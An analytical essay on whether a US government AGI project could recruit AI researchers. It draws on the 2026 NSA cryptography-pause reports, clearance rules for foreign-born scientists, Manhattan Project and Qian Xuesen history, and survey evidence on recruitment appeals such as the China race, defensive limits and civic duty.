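The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, came closer to creating a secret project inside the AI companies. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it.

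The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

The two companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause or a small team. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

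Reuters then reported more sweeping plans, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed sources said that Google had also paused its research and that the NSA was considering requiring clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. The agency might also demand to see important findings first. On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but protecting the companies from foreign spies "actively targeting" their technology and staff, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). VandeHei had found it unclear whether all the companies complied with the request to pause.

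Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted the government's authority over code-breaking, which he called a "huge national security issue". Reuters' sources said researchers and cryptographers at the companies were frustrated by the pause. But nobody has reported who was invited to the small team, or whether anyone refused, so the episode provides almost no direct evidence of scientists' willingness to join.

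A government can turn open research into secret work after scientists have begun it. Under the proposed rule, companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign experts or give the work only to Americans. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own findings. Bethe and Edward Teller lost access to theirs in 1940, when the government classified their paper on shock waves.

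The pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, according to one source, who cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If those estimates also apply to cryptography, the company gave up roughly two-thirds of its lead to stop China from stealing it. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies can do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Secrecy might still give banks and websites time to replace weak encryption, and OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves withholding their methods. But in this case officials responded to a rival by reducing the number of people who could work on the problem.

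### Researchers born abroad

A similar rule for AGI would affect much more of the workforce. A senior researcher at a leading American laboratory told Harris and Harris that the share of researchers born abroad was "well over 50%", and that a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. That is one person's estimate, but published counts are consistent with it. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, looked at who had written papers accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. When Meta named 11 recruits to its new superintelligence laboratory in 2025, all 11 were immigrants and seven had been born in China, according to The New York Times.

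MacroPolo's figures are now four years old and show where people studied, not their birthplace or citizenship. American clearance rules depend on citizenship, so a naturalised citizen from China can get a clearance, although relatives in China may lengthen the investigation and make a refusal more likely. A non-citizen can at most receive a Limited Access Authorization, which allows a person with rare skills to see particular secret material but nothing classified as top secret.

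If a project chose 300 people, about the size of Aschenbrenner's core team, in the proportions that MacroPolo found, about 114 would have first degrees from China, 111 from the United States and 75 from elsewhere. A citizenship requirement would exclude many of the 189 with foreign first degrees, though not those who had since become US citizens. There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many have. The project could replace those excluded with other Americans, but only ones it had ranked lower.

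Harris and Harris call this problem a direct trade-off between security and the supply of talent. They propose a faster clearance process and a large expansion of Limited Access Authorizations. They also want an executive order that would protect companies from lawsuits for dismissing people who failed the new checks. Foreign researchers would therefore have a good reason not to volunteer for vetting, since they could lose their existing jobs if they failed.

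Their concern about China has a basis in fact. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. Harris and Harris also describe Chinese officials threatening the relatives of researchers abroad, and say that former intelligence officers told them China targets people by ethnicity, including American citizens. But a researcher does nothing wrong by coming under such pressure, and a project that treated all such researchers as suspects would lose many who had never helped China and never would.

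### Refugees and security at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project faced the same choice and usually took the risk. In 1940 Army intelligence described Enrico Fermi as "undoubtedly a Fascist" and reported that Leo Szilard was "very pro-German". It advised against employing either man on secret work. Fermi had left Italy because its racial laws threatened his Jewish wife, and Szilard had started the American effort because he feared a German bomb. Fermi was still legally an enemy alien in early 1942, when he needed permission to travel between New York and Chicago. That December he led the team that produced the first controlled chain reaction.

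Most of the refugee physicists had fled the rival, which made their loyalty easier to trust than that of a Chinese researcher who came to California for a doctorate and a good job. But many also had relatives whom the enemy could threaten. Joseph Rotblat's wife was in occupied Poland, and Teller's family was in Hungary, a German ally. Vetters today would treat such ties as a serious risk, but in the 1940s the government needed these physicists badly enough to accept it.

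The decision to admit foreign-born scientists let in Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation and gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young physicist born in New York, also gave the Soviets details of the bomb. A ban on foreign-born scientists would have kept out Fuchs, along with Fermi, Bethe and Teller, but it would not have stopped Hall.

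### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to stop economic spying and the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors also charged university scientists with hiding Chinese funding or appointments, often on applications for government grants. In January 2021 agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT who had become an American citizen. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later. In February 2022 the department ended the initiative under that name. Matthew Olsen, the official who announced the decision, said that he had found no racial bias in the prosecutions, but that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias.

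Between December 2021 and March 2022, researchers surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent who held tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Xie, Lin and colleagues published the results in *Caught in the crossfire* (2023):

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology | 89% |
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher in the United States | 72% |
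| Had thought about leaving the country | 61% |
| Were afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who had held them) | 45% |

If everyone answered both questions, at least half of these scientists wanted to help America lead and had also thought about leaving the country. A recruiter would not have needed to persuade them that American science mattered, but they were afraid of what the government might do to them. For almost half of the grant holders, that fear was a reason to avoid government money. A mistake on an ordinary grant form had become dangerous, and applicants for a security clearance must disclose much more about their foreign contacts.

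The survey has limits. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigns for these scholars, conducted it, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. No similar survey exists from before 2018, so the answers can't show how much of the fear the initiative caused. Anti-Asian violence during the pandemic could also have made people feel unsafe. The questions were also about university research, not secret work on AI.

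The research team counted more than 1,400 scientists of Chinese descent who gave up an American affiliation for a Chinese one in 2021, 22% more than the year before. Better pay and laboratories in China probably explain some of these moves, and the pandemic also disrupted people's plans.

Top AI researchers seem to have been less inclined to leave. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. This is good evidence that suspicion has not driven most of them away. But staying at a company or university is much easier than joining a secret project whose investigators would first look into their family in China, so the 87 are not necessarily available to a recruiter.

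### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen is the best-known scientist the United States lost in this way. He came from China in 1935 to study engineering and studied under Theodore von Kármán at the California Institute of Technology, where he helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the war he had a clearance and worked on secret rocket research. In 1945 the Army sent him to Germany with the temporary rank of colonel, where he questioned Wernher von Braun, the designer of Germany's V-2 missile. Qian applied for American citizenship in 1949.

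In June 1950, the month the Korean War began, the US government revoked Qian's security clearance. The FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, when he went to social gatherings in Pasadena with friends, some of whom were members. Qian denied having been a member. He could no longer do much of his work, and he decided to return to China. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officials held him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but would not let him leave, because he knew too much. He spent five years under surveillance, teaching and doing unclassified research, until the government let him go in September 1955 during negotiations with China over American prisoners.

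The following year Qian became head of the new academy that developed China's missiles. In 1966 China fired a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead across its own territory, and in 1970 it launched its first satellite. Dan Kimball, who had been under secretary of the Navy when Qian lost his clearance, called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

Kimball may have exaggerated what the United States gave away. China would have tried to build missiles without Qian, and in the late 1950s the Soviet Union supplied it with rockets to copy and engineers to explain them. Qian also said after his return that he had spent his American years preparing to serve China. But the government he lived under would have wanted to hear this, and his claim is hard to reconcile with his application for US citizenship.

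Qian clearly worked willingly on secret American projects until the government stopped him because it feared Communism. By the logic of the race argument, his expulsion raised the chance that a rival could succeed and deprived the United States of a capable scientist. The government was more forgiving of von Braun, a former Nazi Party member and SS officer whose missiles had been built with slave labour. Von Braun became an American citizen in April 1955, five months before Qian sailed for China, and later designed the rocket that took Apollo's astronauts to the Moon.

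## Which appeals would bring AI researchers in

Qian was already willing to work for the government, which lost him by turning him away. A national AGI project would also have to win over researchers who aren't already willing to join, most of whom have good jobs elsewhere. Its recruiters could use much the same appeals as recruiters did in 1942, but each appeal attracts different people, and some would put off the specialists the project most needed.

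### "China will get there first"

Officials have already made the appeal to fear of China in its strongest form. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (Elgan, 2026, *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*).

CSET's 2020 question about what would make AI professionals more willing to work on a Pentagon contract gives some idea of whom it would reach. Of the 133 people who answered, 53 already felt positive about such work and 33 felt negative. Aiken and colleagues report percentages, which convert into these numbers of people:

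| Change that would raise willingness | Positive (53) | Negative (33) | Both groups (86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased threat from foreign adversaries | about 21 | 3 | about 24 |
| Administrative or non-combat work | about 13 | 15 | about 28 |

A foreign threat and non-combat work swayed similar numbers of people, but seven in eight of those swayed by the threat already liked Pentagon work, while more than half of those swayed by non-combat work disliked Pentagon work. Emphasizing the threat would therefore work better when a project's supporters are hesitating to leave their jobs. Offering non-combat work would reach five times as many objectors as emphasizing the threat, so it would be the better appeal for a project that already has its supporters and needs some of the objectors.

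These figures can't predict who would take a job. Ticking a box meant only that someone would be more willing to join, so a person whose chance of joining rose from 1% to 2% counts the same as one who would resign tomorrow to do it. People could tick several boxes, so the two totals overlap by an unknown amount. The groups are also small, and three people out of 33 is consistent with a true share of about 3% to 24%, even if the sample was otherwise perfect.

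### Experiments on the race appeal

Several research teams have tested the appeal on the public by varying what people read before they gave an opinion. In a 2018 experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, some Americans read a short article in which a national security official said the country should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. A control group read no article.

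The official's message made little difference, but the study may understate its effect because everyone, including the control group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Musk's warning reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%, but Hawking's had no clear effect, so it is hard to know whether people were responding to the argument or to Musk.

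Experiments that told people something new about other countries found larger effects. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told students he had found something similar, with people's moral qualms going away once they heard that adversaries were deploying such weapons, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

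Fear doesn't easily explain the result for allies, because few Americans expect an ally to attack them. People may have concluded that the weapons were feasible, or that respectable countries considered them acceptable. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes another experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, in which support didn't depend significantly on whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

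Polls show that support for winning the AI race also depends on what people would have to give up. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. But when voters in a 2026 survey had to choose, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

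RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. If the same is true of specialists, a recruiter might do better to talk about what America could achieve than about what China might do.

None of these studies asked people to join a project. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which a random half of a group of AI researchers saw an appeal about racing a rival power and the whole group was then asked whether they would work on a secret project. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by repeating CSET's experiment on disaster relief and battlefield headsets with a sentence about a Chinese project added to half of the descriptions.

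Researchers who join a project to beat a rival might be quicker to cut corners once they are there. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence for this, though only from a simple game. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Their choices depended on what their opponent did and on fear of falling behind, as well as on how much risk they generally liked to take.

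### Is there a race?

Critics object that the appeal describes a race that isn't happening. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main plan for AI never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses mostly on spreading AI through the economy. The Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would require. The article also repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman sought billions of dollars in government money for OpenAI in 2017, telling American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

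The critics also fear that talk of a race could start one. Rendall and colleagues argue that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted, much as Truman's announcement prompted Beria to act in 1950. Transformer describes a 2025 conference in Shanghai, held just as the White House published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Arbel and Tokson add in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026) that the race would not be worth running anyway.

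Defenders of the appeal reply that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. Some Chinese scientists describe it in similar terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes arms-race arguments, quotes the computer scientist Wen Gao calling AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three months.

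Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls that claim "more asserted than demonstrated" but agrees with him that America can't simply stop while China continues.

Recent news supports both sides. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that other Chinese developers talk openly about AI that improves itself. But in the same month, the Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival, and Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails".

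The reply is right that the two countries are competing, but a recruiter needs the narrower claim that China is trying to build AGI first and that its success would be a disaster. Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate AI races with China in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including one to spread AI through the economy. An engineer could take all five seriously and still not see why any of them required a secret laboratory.

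AI researchers can also check some claims about a rival's progress themselves. Arthur Compton had no intelligence about German work in 1942 and had to guess, whereas a researcher today can download Chinese models and test them. Candidates will therefore readily believe a recruiter who says that Chinese companies are close behind, but a recruiter who says that Beijing has a crash program for AGI will need evidence, and may lose the trust of the best-informed candidates without it.

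### "The work is defensive, and the limits are in writing"

Just over 40% of CSET's respondents said they would be more willing to work on projects with defensive applications. Appealing to defence would probably put off few people, but candidates have to believe that the work is defensive. Thousands of physicists refused to work on missile defence even though Ronald Reagan said it would make nuclear weapons obsolete. Rendall and colleagues describe a further difficulty with advanced AI. Some analysts fear that it could produce a leak-proof missile shield, and that a rival left unable to deter an attack might shoot first in a crisis. A general-purpose system would be even harder to describe as defensive, because the same model could be used to plan an attack.

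Recruiters would appeal to many of the people who objected in 2026 by offering a contract with an enforceable ban on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Google and OpenAI staff asked for limits of this kind in their February letter, and many of the signers could have accepted other military work. In CSET's survey, just over 40% of respondents said that a stronger Pentagon commitment on safety, or on privacy and bias, would make them more willing.

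General principles are less persuasive. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and CSET gave its respondents a link to them. More than half of the 72 people who answered said the principles made no difference to their willingness, but nearly all the others said they were now more willing. Two-thirds had never heard of the principles before.

A limit is enforceable only if someone outside the chain of command can see how the government is using the system and stop it. This is hard to arrange when the uses are secret, and Google's classified agreement gave the company no veto. A national project could give cleared inspectors that power, but the government's treatment of Anthropic would make any promise harder to believe. Polling from the week of the February dispute suggests voters would accept such limits. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed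 to Set AI Limits* (2026), 47% of respondents called penalising Anthropic government overreach, while 29% thought it necessary for national security.

Enforceable limits are probably the most promising appeal to people who would otherwise refuse. The evidence comes from a survey and from what objectors asked for at the time. But none of the signers promised to join a secret project that had such limits.

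### "This is the safest place to build AGI"

Some researchers think that AGI is coming and that companies are building it carelessly. A recruiter could tell them that a single well-guarded project, with a lead over its rivals, would have time to make the system safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2024, writing that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to do more safety work.

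The appeal is aimed at safety specialists, whom a careful project would need most. It would put off those who think nobody can yet control such a system and those who fear their own government. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. They add that Aschenbrenner assumed China would not start a war to stop America from building such a system first.

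The safety appeal also conflicts with the race appeal, because a recruiter can't easily say both that China is about to win and that there will be plenty of time for safety work. If the lead is two or three months, as Asia Society reports, using half of it for safety would allow four to seven weeks. None of the surveys described earlier included a question about whether AI professionals would join a government project because it was safer, so nobody knows how many would.

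### "The science is the best in the world"

Interesting work appealed to CSET's respondents, to Glenn Seaborg's wartime recruits and to the weapons scientists Gusterson met, which gives it more consistent support across surveys and history than any other appeal. It would attract researchers who like military work or don't mind it, but would do little to persuade those who worry about how the Pentagon will use the results.

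The appeal of unique problems and equipment may be harder to use for AGI. Los Alamos had problems and equipment that no university could match, but today the leading companies have the computers and the most advanced models. A government project could offer something better only by taking over those resources or building more. It would also have to ask researchers to stop publishing, which respondents named as a drawback of Pentagon work.

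Recruiters can also attract scientists by calling the work basic research. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia rely on a study of Pentagon grant announcements, *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, by Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024). These three researchers downloaded 46,175 American government funding calls and narrowed them to 7,187 Pentagon documents. They used software to sort the documents by topic and identify programmes that recurred year after year, then read selected calls closely.

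One fellowship invited "blue sky" proposals with no particular use in mind, but required them to be relevant to long-term national security. In a call for basic research on laser sensing, the Army suggested the results could help artillery find targets. Widder and colleagues argue that such funding calls give academics "moral wiggle room" while they learn to propose what the military wants.

The study examined what the Pentagon wrote, so it doesn't show why anyone applied. Some applicants may have read the whole call and been happy to help the Army, while others may have added a sentence about soldiers to a project they would have done anyway. But an early version of CSET's survey suggests that the label matters. The 42 people who answered separate questions about the two kinds of Pentagon grant were more positive about basic research than applied research. People who accept because the work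 is called basic research may not be willing to help with its purpose, and a secret AGI project could lose them when they found out what that was.

### "You owe it to your country"

Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, is a prominent advocate of this view. In 2020 he wrote that if the country puts people in harm's way, there is "a duty to give them what they need to do their job". Palantir has since argued more fully on X that Silicon Valley "owes a moral debt to the country that made its rise possible", and that its best engineers are therefore obliged to help defend the nation.

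YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) reports an April poll of 1,120 American adults on 22 statements from that account. YouGov credits the statements to Palantir's feed and doesn't name Karp, so the poll tested the company's wording. Of those polled, 52% agreed with the statement about the engineers' obligation, 20% disagreed and 29% were not sure. Agreement was 70% among people aged 65 or over and 39% among those aged 30 to 44, an age group that includes many AI professionals.

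Fewer people agreed that national service should be universal, with 37% in favor and 38% against. Some people apparently think engineers have an obligation to defend the country but citizens in general do not.

Karp's argument has an advantage over the race appeal, because a debt to the country doesn't depend on what China is doing. But it is hard to show that the debt requires taking a particular job. An engineer might meet that obligation by paying taxes, teaching or working on medicine, or might think that defending the country includes refusing to build tools for surveilling its citizens. The argument also gives little reason to join to a Chinese or British researcher who moved to California as an adult. Karp has a commercial interest in the argument, since Palantir sells software to the military, although that doesn't make him wrong.

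An appeal to civic duty may reach some objectors, because it was the one benefit that CSET's positive and negative groups chose at similar rates. However, only 17 people with negative views answered that question, and those who chose duty may have considered it the best reason available without finding it good enough.

### "It will happen anyway, so join and influence it"

This appeal is that people can't stop the project but could improve parts of it. Many Americans would accept the first part. In the YouGov poll, 60% agreed with a statement that AI weapons will be built whatever happens and that America's adversaries will not pause to debate them.

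Evidence from AI professionals is less encouraging for recruiters. Just under half of CSET's respondents saw the chance to influence the Pentagon as a benefit, but those who already felt positive were significantly more likely to say so. Objectors may have doubted that the Pentagon would listen to them.

Researchers who doubt that they could change policy from inside would have some historical support. James Franck's committee, most of Oppenheimer's advisory committee and Andrei Sakharov all tried, and their governments overruled them on the questions they cared about most. Scientists have had more success with smaller matters. Google, for example, withdrew from a drone contest after an internal review. A recruiter could make the appeal of inside influence more convincing by giving staff a real power, such as a vote on whether to deploy a system. Without such a power, the appeal would mainly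 persuade people who were already inclined to join.

### Recruiting without persuading

A government might not need to persuade many researchers if it could get their work in another way, most simply by paying more. Good salaries helped Livermore keep its staff, and a project run through contractors could avoid government pay scales. But leading AI researchers are already well paid, and someone who came only for the money might leave for a better offer and take secrets with them.

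Taking over whole companies would probably work better. When Google signed its classified agreement, employees had to resign to avoid staying at a company that did such work, and very few did. A government that took over a laboratory and left its staff where they were could expect similarly few resignations. The secure site that Harris and Harris propose would remove this advantage, because staff would have to move house and pass an investigation to keep their jobs, and people who would never have resigned might decline to move.

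Legal compulsion is the least promising of these methods. It is unpopular even when applied to companies. In the ITIF poll, 45% opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply and 35% supported it. Compelling individuals would raise the problem of reluctance that Lev Landau posed for the Soviet Union. Most experiments in AI research fail, so a manager would struggle to tell whether a researcher's failures came from reluctance or bad luck.

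AI could make the biggest difference by reducing the number of researchers a project needs. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in building new AI systems. Suppose a project needed 300 researchers and 3,000 people were good enough. One in ten would have to agree to join. If AI systems did two-thirds of the work, the project would need only 100 people, or one in thirty. The government could then ignore most objectors and choose people who already liked military work, for whom the race appeal seems to work best.

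Each of those 100 people would matter more, however. A recruiter could more truthfully tell them that their work might change who is first, and a single resignation or leak would do more damage. Refusals by other researchers would matter less, because a government that needed only 100 people could probably find them even if most of the profession refused. Edward Teller and John Wheeler, by contrast, struggled to find enough good theorists for the hydrogen bomb.
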